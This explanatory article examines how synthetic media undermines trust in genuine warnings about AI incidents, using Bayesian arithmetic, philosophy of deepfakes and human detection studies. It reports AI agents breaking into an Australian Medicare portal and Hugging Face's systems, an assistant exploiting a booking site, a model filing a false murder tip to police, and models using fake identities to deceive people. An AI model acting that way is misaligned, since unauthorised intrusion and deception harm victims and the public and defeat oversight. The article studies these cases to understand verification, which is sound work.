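# Synthetic media and trust in genuine warnings about AI incidents

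## How a warning about an AI incident reaches the people who must act

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. Much of it now passes as genuine, so people can believe a false report of harm by an AI system or dismiss a true one as fabricated. In June 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. In September OpenAI emailed a report of the breach to an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there began to deal with the message almost 36 hours later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

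That email was a warning, meaning a report that an AI incident has happened or is under way, addressed to people who could act on it. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm, or nearly did. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses a narrower definition. It requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and it calls events that could plausibly lead to such harm AI hazards. Near misses matter for warnings because the person who receives one seldom knows yet whether harm has occurred. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but nobody could tell from an email alone whether that was right.

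A recipient who rejects a genuine report as fabricated makes a false dismissal, and one who believes a fabricated report makes a false acceptance. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the same pair at the scale of whole societies, as cynicism and credulity, and argues that both help people who want to escape accountability. Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake, which is possible because convincing fakes exist. Experimenters have tried to measure this benefit, and *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) applies the term to disasters. False dismissal can also happen without a liar and without benefiting anyone, as when a tired duty officer deletes a real alert as spam.

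Synthetic media can be accurate, although the best-known kind, deepfakes, show people or events realistically but falsely. Stoian (2026) reported in *Ironia OpenAI* that an AI system wrote the email that alerted the Australian authorities. The warning was true, but a reader who treated machine-written text as a sign of fraud would have dismissed it.

### From the event to the response

The people nearest to an incident may not know that an AI system caused it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* recounts that OpenAI came forward afterwards to take responsibility. Attribution, or establishing who or what caused an incident, is open to doubt from the start because a human intruder could have left similar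 traces. A hoaxer can exploit this doubt by doing something alarming and letting people blame an AI system.

The next step is the first record of the incident, such as a server log, a saved conversation or a screenshot. These records can be very unreliable, as they were on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that an outsider could pose as any agent on the site and rewrite any existing post, and that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written something. A prankster could use that flaw to invent a sinister exchange between machines, and anyone embarrassed by a genuine exchange could blame an intruder for it. Records made late are also open to doubt, though less so. OpenAI's security team had documented the Australian breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a review of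 "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". People may ask what happened to the record during such a gap, even if nothing did.

Someone must then turn the record into a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident as possible reporters. Accepting reports from such a wide group also lets in fabricated ones, and a fabricated report can itself be an AI incident. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted a false homicide tip to a Philadelphia police website, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

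Genuine reports can also fail at this step for more mundane reasons. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, a web page for members of the public who find a weakness, directs anyone reporting an actual cyber-attack to a different agency's form. A message that describes both a weakness and a break-in fits neither channel neatly. Australians also have good reason to distrust official-looking email. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists an alleged campaign of about 70,000 AI-generated emails a month that imitated government bodies in the second half of 2025. An unexpected message from a famous company, saying that its own software had broken into a system, could easily look like another scam. In the Medicare case, though, the first day and a half was lost because the message sat unread in an inbox, not because anyone suspected it was fake. Gulf News' *Australia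 PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, drew attention to the use of a public inbox. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

As a report spreads, each copy tends to lose details such as the date, the surrounding conversation, or the name of whoever first vouched for it. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, told Straight Arrow that journalists on deadline may repeat the framing of a company's press release. Fakes also spread through the same feeds as genuine warnings. Beaty notes that when phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts in July 2025, AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views beside the real alert. Viewers who recognize such a video as fake may then trust the genuine message next to it less.

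Services Australia's security staff began checking the warning by testing whether the weakness OpenAI described existed, and within five days of the email they had confirmed that it did. This was a good test because it did not require them to trust OpenAI. But it could not establish who had used the weakness in June, and for that the agency needed logs, either its own or OpenAI's. OpenAI had offered "supporting evidence", but a competent forger would have done the same. Checkers usually look for corroboration, which is support from a second source that does not depend on the first, but AI can imitate this too. Ferrara warns of manufactured "credible witnesses", invented people whose accounts stay consistent across time and platforms, so several witnesses who seem to corroborate a warning may all be the work of one person.

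People then come to believe the warning by degrees and at different times. The prime minister's office and the National Office of Cyber Security learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email. By then the agency had done its own validation, so officials further up could rely on its word instead of judging a stranger's email. Most people come to believe most warnings this way, by relying on an intermediary they trust. A forger who can impersonate that intermediary does not need to fabricate the underlying evidence, and a public that distrusts the intermediary may reject sound evidence.

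Organizations can act before they are certain that a warning is genuine. Services Australia began strengthening its systems while its analysts were still investigating. An organization loses little by making such repairs if the warning turns out to be wrong, but shutting down a widely used service does far more damage, so a small doubt can be enough to delay that decision. Even at this last step, a false all-clear can mislead people. During the 2025 tsunami alert, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly told users that the authorities had cancelled the alert.

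### What the evidence consists of

A flood or an explosion leaves physical traces that many people can see. Floodwater stains walls, explosions break windows across several streets, hospitals fill, and strangers describe the same event from different places. Fake videos can exaggerate the event or show it in the wrong place, but they cannot remove the physical evidence. A resident who doubts the footage can often go and look, at least once the danger has arrived.

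Most AI incidents leave nothing to see. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports Albanese's remarks that an agent sent instructions to the Australian portal between about four and five in the morning and retrieved some files, and that the government heard nothing about it for almost three months. Such an incident leaves only a set of records, which differ in who holds the original and how much work they take to forge.

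| Kind of evidence | Who holds the original | What a forger needs | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | The developer, and often the user's account | A text editor | The developer's log, or the account itself opened before a witness |
| Screenshot | Often nobody, once the page changes | A browser with tools for rewriting a page before capture | The live page or an archived copy |
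| Server log | The developer or the victim | Knowledge of the format | Matching logs at the other end of the connection |
| Company statement | The company | A convincing website or sender's address | The company's official site for authorship; separate records for content |
| Anonymous account | The source, and perhaps a journalist | A plausible persona | A second source with no link to the first |
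| Video of a car or robot | Whoever filmed it | A video generator | Damage, injuries, bystanders, other cameras |

Of the evidence for an AI incident, only video usually shows a scene that strangers can visit. The rest is mostly text or pictures of text, which is the easiest thing to fabricate. Ferrara argues that institutions built their procedures when certain proofs were hard to produce, and that this difficulty made them informative. Transcripts and screenshots were never very hard to fake, but a long and internally consistent server log took real work, and AI reduces that work too.

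The other weakness is that often only the company whose system caused the incident can produce the authentic log. Fortune (2026) reported that eight days after Hugging Face announced its breach, neither it nor OpenAI had disclosed the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it. Company statements may also change as an investigation proceeds. OpenAI's first email to Services Australia mentioned no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. A later iTnews article, *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*, described such access. An early statement can be honest but incomplete, yet a reader who compares the two versions may well trust the next statement less.

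When so few people hold the evidence, anonymous accounts fill some of the gap. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited people familiar with the investigation for its claim that OpenAI failed to notice the Hugging Face attack until well after others had contained it. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* covers a smaller incident and identifies the user whose assistant exploited a flaw in a booking system only as "Andrew". Such sources may be truthful and may have good reasons to withhold their names, but strangers cannot question them.

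A warning is much easier to corroborate when the victim has its own records. Hugging Face published an analysis that counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Its original announcement, quoted by Scientific American, had already described thousands of automated actions and said that the language model behind them was unknown. So the victim reported the attack before the developer admitted to it, and each had its own records. This is about as close as a purely digital incident comes to having independent witnesses. It isn't quite as good, because two companies can share an interest in how a story sounds, and outsiders see only what the two choose to publish. Public bodies can add another account. In August 2026, a UK government agency said that models from two leading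 companies had adopted fake identities to deceive people, according to ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026).

### Three reasons for disbelief

People reject warnings about AI on different grounds. Some say the record is fake, meaning that the log, transcript or video does not come from where it appears to come from. Others say the messenger has a motive, because he or she may gain from being believed, and they may take no position on whether the record is authentic. Others accept that something happened but say the description exaggerates it.

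Critics made the last two complaints about the Hugging Face breach. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reproduces an exchange in which one social media user called the reports about OpenAI's models "basically a marketing pitch". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, did not dispute the breach and thought OpenAI had been reckless, but he told Straight Arrow that the announcement was public relations first and an admission of fault second. Klingebiel objected to the phrase "going rogue", which he thought shifted the blame from the company to the model. Such critics can point out that OpenAI had instructed the model to behave like a hacker in a test. Platformer's answer is that a company under attack has little reason to care where the attacker got the idea.

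People doubt warnings for different reasons, and each reason calls for different evidence. An authenticated log can rebut a claim of forgery, but it won't help someone who thinks the company is advertising, who needs confirmation from a party with no stake. Someone who suspects exaggeration wants details, such as what instructions the agent had, which safeguards were missing and what it reached. For instance, the agent in the Medicare case ran without the safeguards typical of public models, which makes the developer look worse and perhaps makes ordinary products look less dangerous.

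Only the charge of forgery depends directly on synthetic media. Sceptics could accuse a company of self-promotion long before anyone could generate a video, so attributing all such scepticism to deepfakes would badly overstate their effect. In practice the charges overlap. "Marketing stunt" may mean that the company dramatised a real event or that it made one up, and a person who already suspects the motive will probably find forgery easier to believe. The liar's dividend, the advantage of being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, belongs with forgery. For example, a developer could dismiss a customer's damaging transcript as doctored if only the developer holds the log that would settle the matter.

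## Why common fakes weaken true reports: the arithmetic

A recipient can reasonably doubt a genuine warning without suspecting the sender of anything, simply because fabricated warnings have become common. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives the amount of doubt that is justified. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1%, for example, means odds of 1 to 99. In this form the rule is:

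posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | event) / P(report | no event)

The prior odds express what the recipient believed before the report arrived, and the posterior odds express what the recipient should believe afterwards. P(report | event) is the probability that such a report would arrive if the incident had happened, and P(report | no event) is the probability that a made-up one would arrive if it had not. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the report favours the event. A ratio of 1 means the report provides no evidence either way, because it was equally likely to arrive whether or not the incident happened.

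Suppose the duty officer at a water company receives a message saying that an AI agent is tampering with the pumps. She thinks there is a 1% chance of such an incident on any given day, and a real one would produce a message like this 80% of the time. How much she should believe the message depends on how often fabricated messages arrive on days when nothing is wrong. The table gives three possible rates and what each would mean over 10,000 days, with real tampering on 100 of them.

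| Chance of a fabricated message on a quiet day | True messages | False messages | Likelihood ratio | Justified belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 80 | about 1 | 8,000 | about 99% |
| 0.01 | 80 | 99 | 80 | about 45% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 990 | 8 | about 7.5% |

The number and accuracy of genuine messages are the same in every row. Even a fabrication rate of 1% produces more fakes than true messages, because incidents are so rare that fakes can arrive on 9,900 quiet days.

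Fakes therefore do the most damage to warnings of events people already consider unlikely. If the officer had put the chance of an incident at 20% before reading the message, perhaps because a neighbouring company had reported one that morning, the message would leave her 67% sure even at the highest of the three fabrication rates. She would have no such reason to expect an AI incident without precedent, so the same message would leave her less sure.

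The fabrication rate also depends on how a message arrives. Strangers can write to a public inbox like the one that received OpenAI's email to Services Australia, but few people could fake a call from a colleague whom the officer then rings back. The same message can therefore deserve belief when it comes through such a call but not when it comes through a public inbox.

### When a doubtful report is still worth acting on

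The officer doesn't need to be sure an incident is real before she responds. Let p be the probability she assigns to its being real, C the loss from a needless response, and L the loss that a needed response prevents. Her expected loss is (1 − p)C if she responds and pL if she doesn't. Responding is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, when p exceeds C/(C + L).

If the loss is nine times the cost of a needless response, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. The officer should then act on a belief of 99% or 45% but not on one of 7.5%. The rise in fakes has therefore stopped her from acting, although the pumps are in as much danger as before. Her belief falls by more than half between the first and second rows of the table without changing what she does, and then she switches suddenly to inaction when the fabrication rate reaches about 7.3%. Anyone who judged the harm from fakes by how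 organizations respond would see nothing wrong until quite late.

When acting on a fake warning does little harm, a response is justified even if the warning is much more doubtful. If ignoring a real warning did 99 times as much harm as acting on a fake one, the threshold would be 1%, and the officer should at least check the pumps in all three cases. If the two harms were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and she should ignore the message even at a fabrication rate of 1%. These harms can also change, for instance when false alarms in an emergency make people slower to respond to the next alarm.

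Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, use similar reasoning to argue that people may go on trusting images even if fakes come to outnumber honest ones. They base their model on animal behaviour. An insect loses little by visiting a fake flower without pollen, so it does better to keep visiting flowers even when most are fakes, but a few carnivorous flowers could be enough to make it stop. They argue that viewers would also lose little by believing deepfakes if most were funny videos of cats. Fabricated warnings are rarely so harmless. A water company that shuts off a town's supply because of one suffers a real loss, and the case for trusting the next message depends on how much larger the loss from an actual attack would be.

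### What a second report adds

At a fabrication rate of 0.1, the officer's belief after one message is 7.5%. Suppose a second message arrives from someone with no connection to the first sender, and it is just as likely to be true or fabricated as the first was. She multiplies her odds by 8 again, which raises her belief to about 39%, well above the 10% threshold. Over the same 10,000 days, real incidents would produce 64 such pairs of messages and coincidence would produce 99 false pairs, compared with 990 single false messages. A third independent message would raise her belief to about 84%.

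This works only if the messages are independent. If the second message is a forwarded copy of the first, it would have arrived whether the first was true or not. Given that she already has the first, the copy's likelihood ratio is 1, so her belief stays at 7.5% however many copies she receives.

Many cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a forger who has sent one false message follows it with another half of the time, while a real incident produces a second genuine message 80% of the time. The second message has a ratio of only 1.6, so it raises the officer's belief from 7.5% to about 11%. That is just enough for her to act, but it would not be if forgers sent a second message slightly more often.

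People have relied on forgers being slow. In 2016, for example, a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured such a thing, but journalists then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed it. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, points out that the videos were so convincing partly because nobody believed a forger could produce a tailored video overnight. Once people know that a forger can, a second angle adds less, because whoever faked the first video could also have faked the second. A second piece of evidence helps more if the sender of the first could not have supplied it, such as a reading from a pressure gauge that the officer walks over to inspect.

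### Recordings as information and as a check on witnesses

The likelihood ratio also underlies the philosopher Don Fallis's argument, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. Under the definition Fallis took from Brian Skyrms's work on signals, a video carries the information that an event happened if the video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not. The ratio of those two probabilities, which is the same ratio as in Bayes' rule, measures how much information the video carries. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explained the idea by saying that people trust video partly because it used to take so much time and money to fake.

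A genuine video loses information in this sense even though nobody has altered it. Atencia-Linares and Artiga compare it to the coral snake, whose bright stripes warn predators that it is venomous. When harmless milk snakes with similar stripes become common, the stripes become weaker evidence of venom, even though the coral snake has not changed. The loss also depends on the observer, because a predator that could tell the two species apart would lose no information. To illustrate Fallis's argument, they imagine a video of a politician committing a crime, which has a 0.9 probability of being true before deepfakes and 0.5 afterwards. The odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so with the same prior, the likelihood ratio falls to a ninth of its earlier value. In the water company example, it falls to a thousandth.

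Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes cause some loss of this kind but deny that it is serious. They argue that several things keep photographs mostly honest, including the shared interests of the people who take pictures and those who look at them, the punishment of journalists who cheat, and the extra effort that a good fake requires. The argument from effort is weaker now than when they made it. In 2022 they wrote that a convincing deepfake needed a graphics processor, editing skill and plenty of footage of the target, whereas a child could take an honest photograph. Ferrara, writing in 2026, describes the cost of a convincing fake as negligible. Atencia-Linares and Artiga conceded that viewers might stop relying on photographs if honest and dishonest ones became equally easy to make. Shared interests and punishment may still hold the fabrication rate down, but the difficulty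 of making a fake no longer does much to limit it.

People rely constantly on testimony, meaning what others tell them, and Rini argues that recordings have acted as a backstop for it. Sometimes a recording corrects a false statement directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office proved otherwise. Rini thinks recordings matter more for a less visible effect, which is that people have a reason to describe an event honestly and carefully when they know someone may have recorded it. She thinks the gravest danger of deepfakes is that they will gradually discredit all recordings. People would then trust a recording only as much as they trust whoever made it, and witnesses would have less reason to tell the truth.

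We can express this concern with Bayes' rule by adding one assumption. Suppose that an employee of the water company would invent an incident with probability 0.01 when he knows that the company's logs could expose him, and with probability 0.05 when he can dismiss the logs as fake. With the other figures unchanged, the officer's justified belief in his word falls from 45% to about 14%. Nobody has forged anything, and he is speaking to her in person, but his testimony is weaker because convincing fakes exist. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that witnesses lie more now than they did before deepfakes. But if Rini is right, a calculation that treats each piece of evidence separately will understate the damage.

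Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replies that recordings never had the independent authority that Rini gives them. Drawing on the philosophers Dominic Lopes and Sandy Goldberg, he argues that someone watching a video relies on the people who filmed, edited and published it, just as someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it. Such reliance is reasonable because these people follow rules and others punish those who break them. On this view, deepfakes make an existing practice somewhat less reliable, as misleading edits and false captions already did, but they do not change what kind of evidence a video is.

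Habgood-Coote's best evidence is historical. After the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of the Commune's atrocities that he had assembled from posed actors, street scenes and the heads of real people. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes". Newspaper photographs became more trustworthy when photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and began to use "faker" as an insult, even though cameras had not become harder to abuse. Rini anticipates part of this reply. She acknowledges that people lived with doctored photographs for decades without disaster, but argues that video was there to settle doubts about photographs and that nothing comparable exists to settle doubts about video.

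All three philosophers could accept the calculations for the water company. If fabricated reports become more common and nothing else changes, each report deserves less belief, and Fallis's conclusion about information follows from his definition. On one point, Bayes' rule supports Habgood-Coote against Rini, who argues that recordings could no longer correct testimony if they became just another form of it. A video and a witness that each have a likelihood ratio of 8 count equally, and if they are independent, the two together are much stronger evidence than either alone. Habgood-Coote suggests in a footnote that different sources of testimony may already keep one another in check in this way, without any serving as a foundation. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, also looks for a backstop in institutions rather than in digital technology.

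They disagree mainly about why the fabrication rate used to be low. The reason doesn't change the result of Bayes' rule for a given rate, but it affects whether the rate is likely to rise. If forgery was rare because it was difficult, cheap generators should make it common. If it was rare because forgers lost their jobs and reputations, it may stay rare wherever people still have something to lose. Habgood-Coote's history supports the second explanation for newspapers, but people who post anonymously have no profession that could expel them. A duty officer receives reports from both kinds of source, so it would help to estimate the fabrication rate for each separately.

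Even if the officer is justifiably confident that a report is true, she may not know that it is. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* discusses a theory by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard on which a low probability of error is not enough for knowledge. For example, many philosophers think that someone with a lottery ticket can be almost certain it will lose but not know this until the draw. On such a theory, even 99% confidence in a report might fall short of knowledge if a sophisticated fake could easily have arrived instead. This distinction doesn't affect the officer's choice, which depends only on p, C and L.

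### Overestimating how common fakes are

The officer has to estimate the fabrication rate because she cannot look it up, and a wrong estimate can do as much harm as a high rate of fakes. If the true rate is 0.0001 but she believes it is 0.1, she will give each message a 7.5% probability of being genuine when the correct figure is 99%. Over 10,000 days she will receive about 81 messages, 80 of them genuine, and act on none. If she instead believes the rate is 0.0001 when it is really 0.1, she will wrongly accept messages, because she will be almost certain of reports that are nearly always false.

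Several things could push her estimate too high. People may hear that deepfakes are everywhere and apply that to warnings, but most deepfakes have nothing to do with warnings. Rini cites a count by the security firm Deeptrace, which found about 15,000 deepfakes online in the summer of 2019, 96% of them pornographic. That count is almost no help in estimating how often someone invents an attack on a water company. News outlets also report exposed fakes, but not ordinary recordings that turn out to be genuine. Rini expects public quarrels over whether a recording is real to make people doubt the next one, whichever side wins. She also notes that propagandists can create general distrust by flooding people with obvious rubbish, so even fakes that fool nobody can raise the estimate. Habgood-Coote thinks alarmed commentary adds to the problem by presenting manipulation as new, despite its long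 history.

Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, goes further and argues that fakes can threaten knowledge without existing, if they are likely enough to exist in a given environment. He adds that someone who is confident they can tell real science from fake may still decide that the work isn't worth it. Likewise, the duty officer may give up on messages she could have verified because she expects checking them to take too much effort.

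Ferrara argues that whole societies could withdraw in this way, and "may rationally discount digital evidence altogether" as synthetic media spreads. The water company shows how that could happen. At a fabrication rate of 0.1, a single message can never raise the officer's belief to her 10% threshold. She won't act on it whatever it says, so she saves time by not reading it. If her informants notice, some of them will stop writing. If the chance that a real incident produces a message then falls from 80% to 40%, a message would justify a belief of only about 4%, and she would have even less reason to open one.

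The word "altogether" goes too far, though, because a message with a likelihood ratio of 8 is still weak evidence. If an officer keeps it on file, her belief that the warning is true will rise from 1% to 39% when a second, independent message with the same ratio arrives. If she deletes each message as it comes, she will start again from 1% every time and never act. Habits also carry over between settings. Ferrara describes how AI-generated receipts have made companies suspicious of ordinary expense claims, and an employee who has learned to distrust receipts may also distrust a warning about the pumps, although the loss from ignoring it could be thousands of times greater. It makes sense to discount both, but to act on the warning at a lower degree of belief.

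The decline in trust may also have a natural limit. As Atencia-Linares and Artiga observe, deception works only while people trust what the deceiver imitates, so forgers should lose interest as belief falls, much as milk snakes gain nothing from stripes that predators have learned to ignore. This probably holds for fraudsters, who need their victims to believe them. It doesn't hold for people who want others to doubt everything, including anyone hoping to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, because loss of trust is their aim.

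Ferrara's argument is conceptual and has no new data, but it yields testable predictions. He expects people to rely more on authenticated channels, institutions to devote more time and staff to verification, corrections to take longer to reach those who saw a fake, and more people to call genuine evidence false in prominent disputes. He calls the combined burden an "epistemic tax" and expects it to fall unevenly. A large company has the resources to prove where its evidence came from, for example by signing its recordings cryptographically. A customer who has only a screenshot of a chatbot's dangerous advice usually cannot prove this, and people will be less likely to believe the customer even when the screenshot is genuine.

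## How well people, detectors and chatbots tell real from fake

So far the duty officer at the water company has judged a message only by how often fabricated ones arrive. She could also study the message, run it through a detector (software that estimates whether a file is synthetic) or ask a chatbot about it. Each result is further evidence with its own likelihood ratio. If an examiner calls 90% of fakes fake but also calls 45% of genuine items fake, the verdict "fake" has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it should only double her odds that the message is fabricated.

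Both error rates matter, but many studies combine them into a single accuracy figure. Most studies are also about faces, voices or photographs. Far fewer cover screenshots, chat transcripts and server logs, which are the usual evidence for an AI incident. The closest detailed results are for photographs of receipts.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separately measures how well viewers distinguish fakes from genuine items and how readily they call an item fake. It assumes that each item looks fake to some degree, and that fakes look more fake than genuine items on average, though the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Viewers call everything above some cut-off fake, and bias, written c, describes where that cut-off lies.

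Both can be calculated from two proportions. H is the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and F is the share of genuine items that the viewer calls fake:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A viewer with c = 0 has no bias, one with a negative c leans towards "fake", and one with a positive c leans towards "genuine".

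An unbiased viewer with a sensitivity of 1 catches 69% of fakes and wrongly rejects 31% of genuine items. If she becomes more suspicious and lowers her cut-off for calling an item fake by half a standard deviation, she catches 84% of fakes but rejects 50% of genuine items. She is no better at telling them apart, and her accuracy on an even mix drops only from 69% to 67%. A study that reported only accuracy would barely show the change, even though people with a true warning would find her much harder to convince. Advice to distrust everything online could easily have this effect.

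### What people can tell

*As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest summary of how well people tell real from fake. It combined 56 papers with a total of 86,155 participants, whose average accuracy was 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The fakes were made no later than 2024.

| Medium | Results combined | Average accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
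| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

A confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Every interval in the table includes 50%, which is why Diel and colleagues describe performance as no better than chance. But the intervals are wide, and the one for audio is also compatible with people being right four times out of five, so the data don't establish whether people can do the task.

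Diel and colleagues also calculated that participants had a 39% chance of recognizing a fake. If this figure and the overall accuracy figure came from the same experiments, with equal numbers of real and fake items, people must have accepted about 72% of the genuine ones. This estimate is rough because the two figures draw on slightly different sets of results. It would mean a sensitivity of only about 0.3 and a strong tendency to judge items genuine. People in these experiments believed most of what they saw, so the fakes did more harm by being believed than by making people doubt genuine items.

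A later analysis of faces alone gives a similar average with more certainty. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 51 experiments in which 13,197 people judged still pictures. Participants were right 56.1% of the time, reliably above chance, and did better on real faces than on fake ones. In experiments designed to improve detection, they were right 62.2% of the time. Results varied widely between experiments, and Stockner and colleagues advise caution about whether such a small advantage over chance is useful in practice.

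Video has given people more evidence to judge by. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies, most of them of videos with sound, from searches that ended in December 2023. When researchers asked directly whether a clip was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to about 75%. In some other studies, researchers did not mention fakes and only asked viewers what they had noticed. Detection in those studies ranged from 0% to 83.5%, largely because the face swaps varied in quality. People who receive a warning in ordinary life are closer to this second group of viewers, since nobody has told them to expect fakes.

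The review also explains why people reject genuine videos. Poor picture quality and other ordinary flaws led viewers to call authentic videos fake. In one experiment, participants who had been made angry wrongly rejected more real videos, although their overall accuracy did not change. In another, people were more likely to call a real video of Donald Trump or Barack Obama fake if they regarded him as dangerous. A genuine recording of an AI incident could have all of these disadvantages, because frightened bystanders seldom film well and many viewers will already have strong feelings about the company involved.

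It is hard to know whose judgement to trust. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found no significant relation between people's skill with faces and their skill with voices, so an officer who is good at spotting fake faces may not be good at spotting a fake voice on the phone. People are also poor judges of their own ability. In a video study discussed below, participants' confidence beforehand was unrelated to how well they did, although during the task they were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

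### Growing suspicion of genuine recordings

The tendency to believe may be weakening, and the clearest evidence comes from research on speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated an online listening game from 2021, this time with 1,768 players and fakes from 138 speech generators. Players recognized 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same as the 72.9% in 2021, but accepted 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more distrustful of speech in general.

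Players' sensitivity, calculated with the formulas for sensitivity and bias, fell from about 1.21 to 0.92, and their cut-off moved from neutral to slightly suspicious (c of about −0.10). Unbiased listeners with the lower sensitivity would have accepted 67.7% of genuine recordings. About 5 points of the 8.6-point fall in acceptance of genuine recordings therefore came from players being less able to tell real from fake, and the other 3.6 points came from added suspicion. That suspicion also helped players keep up their success at spotting fakes.

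The comparison has weaknesses. Some of the genuine clips came from a collection published in 2022, so the 2026 players did not hear the same real voices as the 2021 players, and a harder set could account for part of the fall. The players had also volunteered to play a game about deepfakes. Practice helped a little, with accuracy at 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, although weaker players may have stopped sooner. The game also gave players the right answer after every clip, and people seldom get that feedback outside the game.

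Photographs have also become harder to tell from fakes. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) showed 165 people a deliberately difficult set of pictures. They were right 54% of the time, after looking for an average of 7.3 seconds. More time might not have helped. In the 2026 study of legal evidence described next, the fastest fifth of answers took around 12 seconds and were 72% correct, while the slowest fifth took around two minutes and were 61% correct. People probably spent longest on the pictures they couldn't decide about.

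### Receipts, transcripts and other text

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) came closest to testing the sort of evidence that accompanies a warning. They collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators produced a counterpart from the description. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 10 real and 10 synthetic pictures. They wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real pictures and accepted 34.6% of the fakes. They caught 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes from the two best generators, no better than chance.

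Participants wrongly dismissed genuine receipts most often, calling 51.3% of them synthetic, compared with 31.2% of genuine photographs of damaged electronics. They also caught more of the fake receipts (70.9%, against 56.9% of the fake electronics photographs), because they were much more inclined to call a receipt fake. Their sensitivity to the difference between real and fake was lower for receipts (about 0.5, against 0.7 for electronics). A verdict of "fake" on a receipt had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (0.709/0.513), so it was almost worthless as evidence.

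People's written reasons help to explain this. Those who rejected a genuine receipt had examined it closely, but they pointed to creases that did not join up, warped edges or uneven lettering, which are all normal in cheap printed paper. Screenshots of a conversation have their own flaws, such as awkward crops and text blurred by repeated copying, and a suspicious reader would probably misread those too. The receipt figure rests on only 119 judgements, though, and 98% of the written reasons were in Chinese, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere.

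Studies of plain text instead test whether readers can tell if a person or a machine wrote it, and most readers do badly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. It also notes that training raised accuracy in another study to only about 55%. Professional readers are not much better. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes an experiment in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. People who use chatbots for writing every day, however, identify machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

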